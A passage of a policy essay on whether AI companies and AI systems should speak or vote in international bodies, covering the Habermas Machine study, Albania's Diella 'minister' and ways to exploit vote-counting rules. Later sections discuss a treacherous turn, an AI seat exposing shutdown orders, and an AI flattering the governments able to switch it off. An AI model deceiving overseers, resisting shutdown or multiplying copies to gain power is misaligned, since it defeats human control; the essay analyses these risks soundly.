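The right to speak should extend broadly, to companies, independent scientists, unions, victims of incidents and civil society groups from poor countries, with money for those who could not otherwise attend. A standing right to submit evidence and answer other speakers would be better than the Security Council's practice of inviting speakers, which lets governments choose their critics. Speakers should declare who pays them, and after hearing them, governments should be able to discuss their decisions without the companies present.

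Disclosure, by contrast, is an obligation that companies should not be able to bargain over. If a company provided information in exchange for a seat, it could threaten to withhold it whenever a vote went badly. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and Anthropic redacted important evidence from METR's assessment. Some secrecy is justified because publishing a software flaw helps attackers, but companies can still report to a regulator confidentially. Tobacco companies released millions of pages of internal documents in the 1990s only because American courts made them.

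An international body could not easily enforce such a duty against a company, so the company's home government would have to write it into national law. The June export order suggests that Washington could make companies comply quickly if it wanted to. Other countries could make disclosure a condition of selling AI in their markets, which would work better for a large market such as the European Union than for a small one.

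The case for giving companies a vote is weak. Without one, they can still share what they know by speaking and disclosing information, and they will carry out a decision if their home government enforces it. A vote would only let them outvote someone who represents a public. Employers have votes in the International Labour Organization, but workers with opposing interests have just as many, and no similar organisation yet represents the people AI could harm.

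Companies could still sign an agreement without having voted on it, as Bremmer and Suleyman propose. If a company's home government made the commitments a condition of its licence, a court could enforce them. Otherwise, the company could sign publicly and then abandon the commitments when a competitor released a better model.

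## Should an AI system itself have a seat?

A company at an international meeting speaks for its owners, but an AI system might speak for its developer, for a government using it or, conceivably, for itself. People who talk about giving AI a seat may mean any of four roles.

| Role | What the AI system does | What the role requires | What anyone has tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool of a delegation | Drafts, translates and predicts reactions for one government | That government's decision, and a diplomat who answers for the result | Albania's ruling party has announced AI assistants for its members of parliament |
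| Neutral adviser or mediator | Works for all sides and proposes texts | Agreement on who builds and runs it, and secrecy for what each side tells it | Experiments with the British public |
| Party with a right to speak | States positions of its own | An invitation or a standing right, and positions that are not just its developer's | Staged appearances |
| Member with a vote | Helps to decide | New founding rules, and a way to count AI systems | A board seat with a vote at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in 2025, but nothing in an international body |

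A government can use AI as a tool without anyone's permission, much as it uses interpreters. The main worry is that many small delegations would rely on the same model, so one company's training choices would influence dozens of countries' positions.

Staged appearances by AI systems show how far AI is from speaking as a party. In October 2022 a robot called Ai-Da gave evidence to a committee of Britain's House of Lords. The committee had sent its questions in advance, and the chair said that the robot was not a witness in its own right and that its creator was responsible for the answers.

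### An experiment in mediation

The evidence is best for mediation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they debated under ideal conditions.

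In a typical session, five people each privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts. The participants then ranked the drafts it gave them, privately criticised the winner and ranked a revised set.

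The researchers compared the machine with human mediators. They chose one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offered that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer on average, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

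Agreement within the groups, measured as the larger side's lead over the smaller side on a question, also rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one of the three main samples, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general rather than from AI.

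Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. They had a proportionate weight of 29% in the first statements and a greater weight of 36% in the revised ones. The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

Unlike these volunteers, ambassadors have instructions from home and good reasons to misstate what they would accept. A delegation that knew the revised statements favoured the minority could exaggerate its objections. The machine also cannot check facts. Each side submits its views to the machine in private, so whoever runs it could learn every government's fallback position. China would be unlikely to confide in a mediator run by Google, or the United States in a Chinese one.

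*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay from Columbia University's Knight Institute, notes that there has been a lot of speculation about AI support for deliberation but few empirical studies. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in a debate. This seems especially important in diplomacy, where the people who negotiate a text often have to make it work afterwards.

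### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI a grander title than mediator. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it minister of state for artificial intelligence and promised that it would rid public contracts of corruption. In a pre-recorded video address to parliament, it said that it had no personal ambitions or interests. Opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

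A year later it was still unclear what Diella did in public tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the head of the procurement agency told journalists the project was still in development and officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. Diella has no staff or budget of its own. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

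Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. IntelliNews reports that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. But an official who can change the software may be able to change the minister's decisions, so replacing a human minister with software moves the opportunity for corruption to whoever maintains it.

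Albanians also disagree about who is responsible for Diella. A decree makes Rama responsible for the virtual ministry, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, but ABC Color reports that nobody ever named a person legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. The actress Anila Bisha is suing the government for €1 million, saying she had agreed to lend her face and voice to the website's assistant but not to a minister. A court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

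Rama still supports the project. He praised Diella in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), and has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as promising that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process manually. This is a sensible safeguard, but it makes Diella a tool of the administration with a minister's title. Rama also plans 83 AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), but these are openly presented as tools.

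### Why give an AI a voice?

Ziesche argues that a seat for AI systems should be considered. He writes that regimes that excluded human communities from government did not last, and that AI systems may soon form such a community. The UN has championed inclusion but has never considered non-human entities, and he thinks it should for once act before a problem becomes urgent. He warns that refusing even to consider AI systems could be a new form of speciesism, or prejudice in favour of one's own species.

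The history only partly supports his argument. Some exclusions lasted for centuries, and they generally ended because the excluded people wanted power and could strike, fight or refuse to pay taxes. An AI system that wants nothing will not press for a vote. Whether it wants one may depend on its developer, who could train it to demand or decline one.

Ziesche's other argument is that AI might reason better than governments, because people make predictable errors and politicians think about the next election and put their own country first. His example is the lack of drastic action on climate change, and he notes that many researchers expect AI to be thoroughly rational. But governments have understood the causes of climate change for decades, and they disagree mostly about who should pay. A perfectly rational AI working for an oil exporter would still defend oil exports. Better reasoning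 justifies asking an AI for advice, but it doesn't determine whose interests should prevail.

The moral argument for a seat is that deleting or retraining an AI system could wrong it, if it has interests. Nobody has shown that any current system does. A model's statements about itself are poor evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing, and Diella's denial of personal interests was part of a government video. Better evidence would justify protection before it justified a seat. The law protects animals and small children without giving them votes, and in New Zealand two human guardians speak for the Whanganui River. A guardian could also speak for an AI system, but would have a conflict of interest if paid by the developer.

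The prudential argument for giving an AI a seat does not require it to have any moral worth. A powerful actor inside an institution makes its promises in public, has somewhere to complain and may lose something by breaking the rules. The great powers were given vetoes in 1945 for much the same reason. The argument works only while the other members can withhold something the actor needs. Otherwise the actor can leave, as Japan left the League of Nations. Membership would also give the AI information. Even a non-voting seat on the Security Council would let it read a draft order to disconnect it. Governments that need to bargain with an AI can do so without making it a member.

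Power does not necessarily give an AI system a right to representation either. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and want checks and balances among the four. On their account, an AI's power is a reason to supervise it, whether or not it should also be represented.

### Who would be speaking?

Ziesche himself warns that an AI might cooperate at first and turn on people later, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. A good record would then be weak evidence that the AI could be trusted. Suppose a council thinks an AI is as likely to be trustworthy as not. If an untrustworthy AI had a 2% chance of exposing itself at each meeting, 100 meetings without incident would raise the chance that the AI was trustworthy from 50% to about 88%. If an untrustworthy AI would instead wait until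 it no longer needed the council, the same record would leave the chance at 50%. This is a strong objection to any seat that the other members could not take away, but a weaker one to a right to speak that they could end at any time.

The developer might also use the AI's seat to promote its own interests. Because the developer chooses the training data and writes the standing instructions, it could make the model favour light regulation without telling it to lobby. The developer's home government could apply pressure too. As a precedent among states, Ukraine and Byelorussia had their own votes in the General Assembly from 1945 although both were part of the Soviet Union, and they voted with Moscow.

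Even an honest AI might not be the same party from one meeting to the next, because its developer could retrain it in between. A council could insist on a fixed version and check a digital fingerprint of its files at each meeting. This would detect retraining but not new instructions from the developer, so the council would need to control those as well. The fixed version would also become outdated, and someone would have to decide whether its replacement was the same member.

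### How many votes?

If AI systems did have votes, any obvious way of counting them would reward somebody for making more.

| Rule | How to gain votes |
|---|---|
| One vote per running copy | Rent more computers |
| One vote per model | Release many slightly different models |
| One vote per developer | Split the company into subsidiaries |
| One vote per distinct set of goals | Train models to have different goals on minor matters |
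| One vote for all AI systems together | Control the choice of the system that casts it |

Giving each copy of an AI system a vote would be cheap to exploit. The UN has 193 members, so 194 copies could outvote all of them in an assembly where each copy and each country had one vote. In the low estimate for a data centre given earlier, each copy needs two chips, so 194 copies would need 388. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, a majority would cost $1,164 for an hour-long meeting. In the high estimate, each chip runs eight copies on average, so 25 chips would be enough, at a cost of $75.

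Extra copies would not even improve the decision. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, but three copies that always make the same mistakes are still right only 70% of the time.

Counting models instead of copies would remove the advantage of having more computers, but a developer can make a new model by slightly retraining an old one. Officials would have to decide how different two models must be to count separately, and developers would aim for the minimum. Even if officials counted only notable models, Segal's figures imply that the United States would have more than twice as many votes as China and Europe together.

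A better voting rule would not solve the problem of duplicate voters, because any rule that uses only the ballots would treat ten copies of an AI the same as ten people who agree. The Habermas Machine, for example, chooses among draft statements by a method with a property called independence of clones. This property keeps nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote, but it does not stop copies of a voter from adding votes.

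Counting distinct sets of goals fits the purpose of a vote better. Arbel and colleagues argue that copies with the same goals are for many purposes one agent. But nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably, and a developer could create superficial differences between copies to gain votes. A single vote for all AI systems would at least limit the damage. For example, an extra Security Council seat without a veto would carry well under 1% of the voting power. Developers would still fight over whose system cast the vote.

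### Observer status as a middle course

An observer can usually attend open meetings and speak, but has no vote. At the UN, the General Assembly decides who gets observer status. Since 1994 the Assembly has reserved it for states and intergovernmental organisations, so an AI system would need an exception, like those made for the International Olympic Committee in 2009 and the International Chamber of Commerce in 2016.

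Businesses have tried something similar. In February 2024, IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. It analyses data for the directors, who could get the same analysis from a program with no place on the board.

An adviser answers questions, while an observer can raise matters nobody asked about. That is useful only if the AI has something of its own to raise. Otherwise, observer status gives its developer another speaker. Observer status does avoid most of the counting problem that comes with a vote, and governments could withdraw it. They could also grant it for a year at a time, exclude the AI from closed meetings, publish its instructions and require a named organisation to answer for what it says.

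Before granting even this, governments would need evidence on several points:

- **Stable aims.** Copies of the system should make the same choices over months, in different languages and when the choice costs them something, such as computing time they could have used for another task.
- **Honesty about those aims.** The system should behave the same way when it has no reason to think anyone is testing it, and researchers should be able to confirm its aims by examining how it works internally.
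- **Independence from its developer.** Its positions should not follow the developer's commercial interests. Outsiders could test this by asking it to judge rules that would hurt the developer and rules that would hurt a competitor.
- **Interests.** If it claims to speak for itself, there should be evidence beyond its own statements that events can go well or badly for it.

To accept an AI system as a mediator, governments would mainly need evidence that it is impartial, accurate and able to keep secrets. They could gather this evidence by testing the system on old negotiations whose outcomes they know. Giving it a vote would require much stronger evidence, because a vote can impose the AI's choices on people who disagree.

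Independence is the hardest condition to meet safely. An AI is clearly independent of its developer if the developer can no longer change its aims, but that is also very close to a loss of control. Governments could reduce this conflict between independence and control by having several countries hold the system's files jointly. All of them would have to agree before anyone retrained it, but any one of them could switch it off. The developer could then no longer change the AI's positions alone. But because any of those countries could switch it off, the AI would have a reason to say what they wanted to hear.
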